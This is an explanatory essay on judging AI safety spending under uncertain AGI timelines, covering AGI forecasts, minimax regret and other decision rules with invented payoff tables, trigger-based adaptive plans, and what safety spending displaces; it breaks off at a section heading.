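# Low-regret investment in AI safety research when AI timelines are uncertain

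## What is a low-regret investment, and how uncertain are AI timelines?

A low-regret investment is one that loses little compared with the best alternative, however the future turns out. Government advisers, AI companies and charitable funders use the idea to defend spending on AI safety when nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI, meaning AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, may be two years away or thirty. A ministry setting its research budget, or a foundation deciding whether to fund doctoral students, must commit money without knowing the date. The value of that spending depends a good deal on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in two years, students starting a five-year doctorate now will finish too late to help. If it arrives decades from now, a safety test written for the models of 2026 may be useless on the machines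 of 2045.

Waiting to decide until the date is clear would probably not help. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty is likely to last until the events happen, when only crude responses remain. This is why people look for spending that makes sense under several possible dates.

### The origin of "no-regret" in climate policy

Climate negotiators faced a similar problem. On 30 January 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker told delegates from more than 40 countries that governments should probably not wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty about global warming, and that the first steps should stand on their own merits, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. Energy efficiency was the usual example. It lowers carbon dioxide emissions, but it also reduces a country's dependence on foreign oil and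 improves its balance of trade, so the country gains even if warming proves harmless. The newspaper's report does not use the phrase "no regrets", but *January 30, 1989*, a post on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays, attaches it to the speech.

By the mid-1990s, climate economists had defined a no-regret measure as one whose benefits, such as cheaper energy and cleaner local air, equal or exceed its cost to society, excluding the benefit of limiting climate change. This is a hard test because a measure passes only if it would be worth having even if the feared danger never appeared.

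"No regrets" began as a reason to act early on climate change but became a reason to stop at the cheap measures. Bert Bolin, the Swedish scientist who chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, said at the time that efficiency was critically important but would not be enough, and that the difficult decisions concerned the switch away from fossil fuels. Baker's government did not want to go that far, and All Our Yesterdays recounts that it threatened to stay away from the Rio summit if the treaty set emissions targets and timetables for wealthy countries. The economists who defined the term thought that the risk of serious damage, together with ordinary risk aversion, justified going beyond no-regrets measures. Likewise, a list of AI safety projects that are worth funding anyway is not evidence that those projects are enough.

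### No-regret, low-regret and robust

In *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND, an American policy research organisation, applies the strict meaning to AI by asking which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises. Some AI safety work might meet this standard. For example, a government team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would be a no-regret investment if its tests also stopped hospitals and ministries from buying unreliable software, and the savings covered the team's salaries. A study of how to catch deception by an AI system far more capable than its overseers would have difficulty meeting it, because the study would have few other benefits to offset its cost if the danger never materialised.

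The "low-regret" standard is looser in one way, because it allows a small loss in the harmless scenario. It is stricter in another, because it compares each option with the best use of the same resources (decision theorists call the shortfall "regret"). An investment can therefore be no-regret and still be a bad choice. For example, a programme might cost $10 million and return $11 million in every scenario. If the same money and staff could have produced work worth $200 million in the scenario where AGI comes early, the funder who chose the programme has a great deal to regret. The case for a safety project must therefore show both that the project returns more than it costs and that the same resources could not have done much better elsewhere. Much of the dispute over such projects concerns the second point.

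An option is robust if its results are acceptable in every scenario, even if it is not the best option in any of them. Robustness compares an option with a minimum standard, whereas regret compares it with the alternatives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean the ability to withstand shocks. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and the researchers checked it. The report also calls for strategies that are flexible, so that they can serve different objectives as circumstances change, and adaptive, so that they can respond to unforeseen events. It warns that fixed investments will not be enough if AI develops faster than people now expect.

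### Four kinds of work

The candidates for low-regret spending fall into four categories. Technical safety research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to limit the damage when they do not. In one scheme, a weaker but trusted model checks the code that a stronger model writes before anyone runs it. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside their model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Capability evaluation tests what a system can do, especially whether it can do dangerous things. The research organisation METR, for example, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AI systems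 usually fail at it. Governance capacity is the staff, expertise and legal means that let public bodies understand AI and respond to it. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is an example.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. A complete timeline is a probability distribution over years, but people usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival.

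Several groups publish such forecasts. The AI Futures Project, some of whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives separate medians for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events). Lee (2026) gives the panel's definition in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone can score AGI forecasts. The AI Impacts survey of thousands of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, appeared in a journal in 2025, but the answers date from 2023. Metaculus is a public website that pools its users' forecasts.

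| Forecaster | Event | Median | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | mid-2028 | April 2026 | AI Futures Project |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | April 2026 | AI Futures Project |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
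| Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2026 | Forethought |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 2026 | Forethought |
| Superforecasters | AGI, as the panel defines it (next row) | 2047 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
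| AI experts | AGI: AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 | April–May 2026 | Lee |
| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |

The newest statements, from October and November 2026, mostly fall at the early end of this range. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, Inc. Russia reported. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported experts' warnings that superintelligent AI,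 a level beyond AGI, may come as soon as 2027.

There is reason to question company leaders' forecasts, since they have products to sell and Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take notice. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. This is a reason to discount the later median forecasts somewhat. However, 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2047, and Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

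### Why the forecasts differ

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. Respondents to the same AI Impacts survey gave two answers 69 years apart because one question was about what machines could do and the other also required the economy to adopt them in every job. Sarma and colleagues note that even with a single definition, reframing the question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. With a loose enough definition, AGI is already here according to 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers in an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews, which Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The question was about systems that do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" but, as Lee complains, does not define AGI.

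Forecasters also attach different conditions to their dates. The AI Futures Project explained in August 2026 that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would make the real date later. The Forecasting Research Institute's years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which superforecasters considered 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is therefore about 40%, half of that 80%.

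Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. In 2023 Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. According to Forethought, their medians were far apart, although the three distributions overlapped a good deal. Since then Kokotajlo's median has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

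A calculation from the AI Futures Project shows how such gaps can arise. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at an AI company. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an excess over 1 that doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder arriving at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives the spring of 2028. But present uplift is hard to measure, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly its lower bound. Starting there, the excess has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes nearly nine doublings and gives the spring of 2030. Two people who agree on the milestone and the growth rate can thus differ by two years because they estimate present uplift differently.

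The larger disagreement is about how soon AGI will follow once AI can automate software work. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, but expects AGI twenty years later. Kokotajlo expects a much shorter gap, because he thinks that AI that automates coding will soon speed up AI research. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of the researchers thought that AGI still needs a fundamental discovery, and nobody knows how to predict when that would happen. Sarma and colleagues observe that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

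These forecasts also change quickly. In the three months before April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. A funder who had built a five-year programme around either earlier date would have had to redesign it within those three months.

### Three arrival scenarios

Three scenarios are enough to test most investments. In early arrival, AGI comes before 2030. Today's companies probably build it with methods developed directly from current ones, and safety work helps only if it produces results within about three years. In middle arrival, AGI comes between 2030 and the mid-2040s. There is time to train researchers and build institutions, but much else will have changed. Forethought, using 2035 as an example, points out that large language models did not exist nine years before 2026, so the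 leading firms and the core technology could both be different. Late arrival covers everything after that. By then, work tied to the details of present systems will probably have lost its value, while a research field or public institution founded in the 2020s will have had decades to grow.

A careful forecaster gives weight to all three views. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, gave a 28% chance that AI matching top experts arrives during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next term. He gave more than 10% to dates after 2050. Ord's central 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

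Critics of the low-regret claim make four objections. The first is that safety projects use money, skilled people and computing power that might do more good elsewhere, so even a project that looks small can displace a better one. The second is that much of the work should wait, because later researchers will have better tools and will know what the dangerous systems look like. The third is that funders should focus on the case where advanced AI arrives early instead of spreading their money across all dates, because the world is least prepared for that case and each contribution would matter most in it. The fourth is that new testing bodies and government expertise create pressure for regulation before anyone understands the technology well enough to write good rules.

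## How can investments be compared when the probabilities are disputed?

Most of these objections amount to the claim that other work, or the same work at another time, would do more good. To test that claim, a funder has to compare projects whose value depends on AI timelines, which forecasters dispute. Decision theorists call it deep uncertainty when the people involved cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Planners of power grids and flood defences face it regularly. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) give the example of British home heating, much of which may switch to hydrogen or to electric heat pumps. The outcome depends on government decisions, technology and public attitudes. Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to assign the probabilities, but planners still have to decide how much generating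 capacity to build.

### A worked example

A funder with a fixed budget has four options in this example. A crash programme puts everything into tools that developers could use on present systems within three years. General capacity means training researchers and building teams that evaluate AI systems. Foundational research is theoretical work with a horizon of decades. The last option is something unrelated to AI, such as public health. The payoffs below are invented and show net benefit in arbitrary units.

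| Option (invented payoffs) | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| General research and evaluation capacity | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Long-horizon foundational research | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Spend elsewhere | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The crash programme does best if AGI arrives before 2030. If AGI arrives in 2055, the programme's tools will be long obsolete and its money spent, so it scores −2. Foundational research has the opposite profile because it yields nothing usable within three years. Capacity does best in the middle scenario, when the people it trained are in mid-career, but its evaluation teams produce some results immediately. Nobody knows the true numbers, but these are enough to show how the main decision rules work and where their recommendations differ.

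### Dominance and expected value

The payoff of option a in scenario s is w(a, s). Option d dominates option c if w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) in every scenario and w(d, s) > w(c, s) in at least one. Anyone who accepts the payoffs then has no reason to choose c. Capacity dominates spending elsewhere, because its payoffs of 6, 8 and 5 all exceed 2. It does not dominate the crash programme, which does better in early arrival, or foundational research, which does better in late arrival. According to the economist Charles Manski, decision theorists agree that choices should respect dominance. He writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that the hard part is choosing among the options that remain.

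The traditional way to do that is to give each scenario a probability p(s) and choose the option with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = p(early) × w(a, early) + p(middle) × w(a, middle) + p(late) × w(a, late)

With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, capacity scores 1.8 + 3.2 + 1.5 = 6.5. Foundational research scores 5.1, the crash programme 4.0 and spending elsewhere 2. But a funder who thinks AGI will probably come soon might use 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The crash programme then scores 7.6 and capacity 6.3.

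The crash programme beats capacity when 4 × p(early) is greater than 4 × p(middle) + 7 × p(late). This requires the probability of early arrival to be above 50%, and is always true once that probability passes about 64%. A funder who gave early arrival a 65% chance would therefore choose the crash programme on these payoffs. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts is 2030, which leaves at most half of the probability before that year. If that is the relevant milestone, he would choose capacity. So even among people who expect AGI soon, a fairly small difference in probability can change the choice.

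### Maximin and minimax regret

Some funders will not accept any set of probabilities. One rule that does without them is maximin, under which the funder looks at the worst payoff of each option and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest:

choose a to maximise min over s of w(a, s)

The worst payoffs are −2 for the crash programme, 5 for capacity, 0 for foundational research and 2 for spending elsewhere, so the funder chooses capacity.

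Maximin has a serious weakness when one scenario is bad whatever anyone does. Suppose that early arrival causes 20 units of damage to society under every option. The early column becomes −10, −14, −20 and −18, and now contains each option's worst payoff. A maximin funder therefore switches to the crash programme and ignores the middle and late columns, although the extra damage was the same for every option. Anderson and Zachary warn of this in the heating example, where the cost of hydrogen pipes could end up determining how many power stations to build. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers economic models of climate change, describes maximin's choices as often too conservative. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that the rule was "ultrapessimistic" and could lead people to act as if they had learned nothing from experiments. In *Econometrics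 for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) confirms this for clinical trials, where a doctor who follows maximin ignores the data whatever they show.

Savage's 1951 paper is also the origin of minimax regret. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same scenario:

R(a, s) = max over d of w(d, s) − w(a, s)

The funder finds the largest regret of each option and chooses the option for which it is smallest:

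choose a to minimise max over s of R(a, s)

In the example, the best payoffs are 10 for early arrival, 8 for middle arrival and 9 for late arrival. The regret for each payoff is the best payoff in its column minus that payoff.

| Option (invented payoffs) | Regret, early | Regret, middle | Regret, late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 0 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| General capacity | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
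| Foundational research | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Spend elsewhere | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Capacity wins easily. The 20 units of unavoidable damage would make no difference here, because they lower the best payoff in the early column by the same amount as the others.

Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost (the equivalent of maximin) gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325. In this very simple setting, minimax regret did only slightly worse than that planner, without using probabilities.

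The rule can also justify dividing a budget, as Manski shows for a health planner who is unsure which of two treatments is better. Splitting the patients guarantees some error but avoids the larger one that could come from giving everyone the same treatment. The same applies to a funder choosing only between the crash programme and foundational research, if half the money buys half the payoff. The largest regret is 11 if everything goes to the crash programme and 10 if everything goes to foundational research. Putting about 48% into the crash programme and the rest into foundational research reduces it to 5.2. A funder who maximised expected value would put everything into whichever had the higher score. Splitting does not help in the full table, because any move away from capacity increases regret in the early or the late column.

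### Why a no-regret investment can still have regret

Capacity returns more than it costs, and more than spending elsewhere, in all three scenarios, so a policy adviser could fairly call it a no-regret investment. It still has regret in the formal sense, because it returns 4 units less than the best option if AGI arrives either early or late.

Spending elsewhere also passes the policy test, because it returns 2 units whatever happens, but its largest regret is 8 units, twice that of capacity. Capacity's largest regret, 4 units, is still 40% of what the funder could have gained in early arrival, and whether that counts as "low" is a matter of judgement.

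### How a rejected option can change the choice

Minimax regret has a well-known defect, which a hypothetical fifth option illustrates. An institute that works only on the problems of the second half of the century would have a value of −5 in early arrival, 0 in middle arrival and 16 in late arrival.

| Option (invented payoffs) | Largest regret without the institute | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
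| Crash programme | 11 | 18 |
| General capacity | 4 | 11 |
| Foundational research | 10 | 10 |
| Spend elsewhere | 8 | 14 |
| Institute | – | 15 |

The institute raises the best payoff in late arrival from 9 to 16, which adds 7 to the regret of every other option in that column. Capacity's largest regret is now 11. Foundational research's is still 10, because its worst case is early arrival, where the best payoff hasn't changed. Adding the institute to the options therefore makes the funder switch from capacity to foundational research, even though the funder rejects the institute.

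This result violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out this failure in 1954 and considered it very serious. Choosing by expected value avoids the problem. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the institute scores 3.3 and capacity still ranks first with 6.5.

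Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker principle, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses as one of the axioms for the rule. If a new option is not strictly the best in any scenario, adding it cannot change the choice among the old ones, unless the funder chooses the new option. This principle covers a proposal with payoffs of 5, 5 and 8, but not the institute, which is the best option in the late-arrival scenario.

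The defect also lets people manipulate the rule. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option which is the sole best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds the right extra option. In the original table, a supporter of the crash programme could submit a reckless variant with payoffs of 20, −5 and −5. The largest regret of capacity would rise to 14 and that of the crash programme would stay at 11, so the crash programme would become the minimax-regret choice. When Anderson and Zachary wrote, National Grid, then the operator of Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret every year to help decide which network upgrades to start. Applicants to a research funder could manipulate the rule in a similar way, since they write the proposals.

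In another of their examples, a planner decides whether to approve a project. Without the project, the planner pays 0 in scenario A and 4 in scenario B. With it, the planner pays 3 in A and 0 in B. Considered alone, the project is worth doing, because its largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for doing nothing. If there are two identical projects whose costs add up, the largest regret is 6 for approving both, 8 for approving neither and 4 for approving one, so the planner approves only one. A committee that reviewed safety grants one at a time could therefore fund projects that it would have rejected when looking at the whole portfolio, even if the projects had no effect on one another.

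The choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of options. If the funder in the invented example deletes the early-arrival column, the largest regret of foundational research falls to 2, below capacity's 4. Deleting a scenario amounts to giving it a probability of zero, while keeping it gives it as much influence as any other, however unlikely it is. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner is choosing amounts of n different things, no more than n + 1 scenarios determine the answer under fairly general conditions, even if the analysis includes hundreds. They conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities in this way often end up relying on an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

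### The defence of minimax regret and the Bayesian reply

Manski does not think minimax regret should be abandoned because it violates independence. He observes that Chernoff stated his intuition but gave no argument for it. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that a decision rule should not be judged simply by whether it obeys an axiom, because the context of the decision matters. Manski judges the violation by whether it makes people worse off. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it, so the funder does not make an obvious mistake by following the rule. Foundational research, which the rule selects after the institute appears, is therefore a defensible investment.

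Manski also thinks that regret measures the right thing, because an option's largest regret is the most that a funder can lose by not knowing the true scenario. An option whose largest regret is small is close to the best in every scenario, which is useful to a funder who cannot honestly state probabilities. He calls choices that minimize the largest regret "reasonable" but accepts that nobody can prove them optimal.

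A defender could add that the institute is relevant because its proposal shows that the funder, by choosing capacity, gives up a possible gain of 16 units if AI arrives late. That is a good answer if the institute could deliver the 16 units, but not if the proposal is a decoy that nobody intends to carry out.

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities and maximise expected value, have a strong reply. In 1954 Savage himself published a set of axioms for rational choice and proved that anyone who follows them acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Minimax regret can violate such axioms. Anderson and Zachary prove a related result for rules that minimise a continuous function of the regrets, provided the function never falls when a regret rises. If there are at least three options and such a rule respects independence of irrelevant alternatives,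 it gives the same choices as minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A funder who wants to use regret must therefore either accept violations of that independence condition or, in effect, use probabilities.

The invented example shows why this bothers Bayesians. Once the institute is on the list, foundational research has the highest expected value only if the probability of early arrival is below about 17%, so a funder who chooses it acts as if they believe that. Before the institute was proposed, the same funder chose capacity, which is the best choice at much higher probabilities. But a new grant proposal is not evidence about when AGI will arrive. A Bayesian would say the funder should state a belief openly and let others criticise it.

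Manski answers that people often have no credible belief to state. Some Bayesians recommend a standard default distribution, but they disagree on which one, and the choice affects the decision. This objection is somewhat persuasive for AI timelines, where well-informed forecasters have medians decades apart. It is less persuasive when the decision depends only on a broad question, such as whether early arrival is more likely than not, because many people could answer that without being able to defend a full distribution.

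People who can't agree on exact probabilities can still compare investments if they can narrow the probabilities down. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) uses a set of probability distributions, and one option dominates another if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. If the funder's advisers agree only that early arrival has a probability between 20% and 45% and that late arrival has a probability of at most 40%, capacity has a higher expected value than each of the other three original options under every distribution they allow. The advisers then don't need to agree on exact figures to rank capacity above those three.

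If one of the forecasters insists that early arrival could be as likely as 70%, neither capacity nor the crash programme dominates the other, but the funder can still compare the worst expected loss from each choice. That loss is 1.6 units for choosing capacity when the crash programme was better, and 3.6 for the opposite mistake. For disputes over AI timelines, this method is probably more useful than either pure approach, because it uses what the forecasters agree on and shows which disagreements would change the decision.

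### Robust Decision Making

All these rules take the list of options as given. Robust Decision Making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, can improve the options. Analysts usually begin with a forecast and then look for the best plan under it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two typical outcomes of this "predict-then-act" approach under deep uncertainty. Either the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they adopt a plan that fails when events depart from the forecast. Analysts using Robust Decision Making start with a candidate plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail.

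The analyst first lists the uncertain factors and gives each a wide range. For a programme to train safety researchers, these might include the year AGI arrives, how much the technology changes before then, how long new researchers take to become productive and how many leave for other work. A computer then simulates the programme in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values.

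The analyst then sets a standard, such as a minimum payoff or a maximum regret, collects the futures in which the plan fails to meet it and looks for what they have in common. Early AGI may be only part of the explanation. For example, the training programme might fail mainly when AGI arrives before 2029 and new researchers need more than three years to become productive. It might do well if AGI arrived on the same date but training were faster.

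In response to that finding, the funder could recruit experienced engineers from other fields, who need less training, and reserve some places for students. The analyst then tests the revised plan against all the futures again, partly to check that the change has not caused new failures. They repeat this process until the funder is prepared to accept the remaining failures or preventing them would cost too much. The parties consider probabilities late in the process, if at all. Even then, they don't have to agree on a full timeline, only on whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to be worth insuring against.

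Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components. The models differ in their assumptions about population and economic growth, the climate's response, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. The researchers calculated the best path for cutting emissions in each model, then tested each of the 100 resulting policies in every model and calculated the regret for all 10,000 combinations.

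The minimax-regret policy, which minimises the largest regret, eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy that maximises expected welfare, treating all 100 models as equally likely, does so nearly thirty years later. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case.

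Fast cuts did so well in the simulations because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. The worst cases were futures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. A planner can see from this which uncertainty to worry about, which an average over the models would have hidden.

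Some of the thirty-year gap may come from how Rennels and colleagues set up the comparison, and not from the decision to minimise regret. They also ranked the policies by average regret instead of largest regret, and the winner again reached zero emissions in 2050. Minimising average regret and maximising average welfare always lead to the same choice if the options, weights and units are the same, so at least one of these must differ between the two calculations. One difference is that the equal-probability policy was not among the 100 candidates. The study also ranks fixed policies without revising them, so it illustrates the testing stages of Robust Decision Making better than the final one.

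### Plans with triggers

A revised plan can be adaptive, meaning that the funder decides in advance which indicators to watch, what level of each will trigger a response, and what that response will be. This lets the funder begin before the uncertainty is resolved and change course as it shrinks.

In the invented example, the funder could start with general capacity and add two triggers. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, the funder moves staff and money to the work in the crash programme. If progress stalls for several years, the funder moves them towards foundational research. Suppose this plan scores 8, 7 and 7. It does slightly worse than plain capacity in middle arrival, because of false alarms and the disruption of moving people around, but its largest regret is 2 instead of 4. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its expected score is 7.7, which narrowly beats the crash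 programme, so even a funder who expects AGI soon might prefer it.

Keeping options open and learning more before choosing produce these gains only if the information arrives in time to act on it. If the signs of early arrival come too late, the payoff in that scenario drops back to 6 and the largest regret returns to 4. Adaptive plans are therefore weakest against a sudden early arrival, the scenario that most worries many supporters of AI safety work.

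Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of planning for AGI and suggest two triggers, either of which would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. One is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The RAND report also matches different policies to different evidence. Safety and security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, while help for workers can wait until there are signs of job losses or other labour market effects. Investment in innovation should continue on any timeline. Annual reviews would be too slow if the most important advances come in the late 2020s, so the report recommends indicators that planners can follow in real time.

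AI companies already use triggers in their safety policies. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical risk levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Each sets out stricter safeguards for models that pass certain tests. These policies govern how a company handles its own models and do not specify when a foundation or ministry should move its research budget. Mengesha criticises them for treating each hazard separately and relying on internal measurements. They have no triggers for problems that spread from one field to another, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety controls of a biology laboratory.

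Robust Decision Making appears to have made less headway than triggers. Mengesha presents it as an alternative that frontier AI policy has neglected, but does not simulate any plans. Mengesha instead proposes a public registry of responses. A government body would publish a set of scenarios chosen by an independent panel, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would be used to look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Minimax regret has been applied to AI at least once, in an exercise on how much computing power a laboratory should give to safety.

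Such a registry would face the same practical difficulties as any plan with triggers. Alarms that go off too easily lose credibility, and people will press to relax them, while alarms that go off too late let harm build up unnoticed. The data and analysts also need funding every year, even when nothing happens. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, the monitoring declines into occasional reviews that give no early warning.

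## What does safety spending displace, and how much is justified?

People who want to spend on AI safety now often argue that preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues set out this asymmetry argument and a reply to it in their RAND report on AGI forecasting. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may respond with chaotic regulation. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a country that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring systems earlier than necessary, but can still use them.

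Critics reply that money and people devoted to speculative scenarios can't go to present problems or beneficial uses of AI, and that early regulation can do damage of its own. These losses are spread out and arrive late, so people tend to give them less weight than a vivid disaster. The RAND report also warns that the asymmetry argument can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending", because anyone can defend one more project by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

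Sarma and colleagues respond by recommending investments that are useful in every scenario. They still rely on the asymmetry for safety and security policy, where they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They argue that a dangerous capability would harm an unprepared country far more than building testing facilities too early would. This is a reasonable argument for funding a testing team, which costs little, but a poor one for spending several per cent of national income.

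### What the asymmetry leaves out

Suppose that an unprepared society would lose $1 trillion if AGI came early, and that a preparation programme costs $1 billion. (Both figures are invented.) The loss is a thousand times the cost, but the programme pays for itself only if

chance of early arrival × share of the loss prevented × size of the loss > cost

If the chance of early arrival is 20% and the programme would prevent 0.1% of the loss, the expected benefit is $200 million, a fifth of the cost. If it would prevent 1%, the expected benefit is $2 billion, twice the cost.

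The asymmetry argument only compares the loss with the cost. A supporter also has to show that the programme would reduce the risk, that its cost has a limit, and that no other use of the money is better.

The effect on risk is usually the hardest of these to show. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. The asymmetry looks strongest when AGI arrives very soon in an unprepared world, but that is also when slow preparations help least.

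A programme's budget caps its cost only if the programme has no harmful side effects. Hiring fifty people to test AI models costs their salaries and takes them away from other work. A policy that delayed a useful AI system by a year would cost much more than the salaries of the officials who ran it, because patients and businesses would get the benefits a year later. Safety research that also makes AI more capable has a harmful side effect that its budget doesn't include.

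The invented example also shows why the argument sets no limit on spending. After the society has spent its first billion, it still stands to lose nearly $1 trillion, so the second billion looks just as cheap by comparison, and so does the hundredth. Spending should stop when the next billion would prevent too little of the loss to be worth spending, and the size of the loss doesn't show when that happens.

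### What the money and people would otherwise do

What a safety project displaces depends on who pays for it. A ministry with a fixed budget for AI might otherwise investigate fraud that uses cloned voices, or check whether software is wrongly denying people benefits. People are suffering these harms now, and the ministry can measure whether its work reduces them. A foundation that exists to reduce catastrophic risks might otherwise fund pandemic monitoring or work on nuclear weapons. An AI company might otherwise use the same computing power to build better models or to serve customers, some of whom are looking for new drugs. If a donor would otherwise have bought a larger house, the project displaces almost nothing of public value. The same project can therefore be a better use of money for some funders than for others.

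A safety project's budget can also understate what the project displaces. A researcher who joins it gives up other work, perhaps in medicine or computer security, which may have been worth more than the salary. If only a few hundred people can do a certain kind of research, doubling the budget may mostly raise their pay and move them between employers. The displaced work may itself be safety work, so a new project can attract excellent staff and add very little to the field.

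Money also seems to be short, at least in places. Leading AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million. The fund chose one group of grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That number doesn't show how many proposals were good, but it suggests the fund could have spent more without running out of applicants.

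### Jones's calculation

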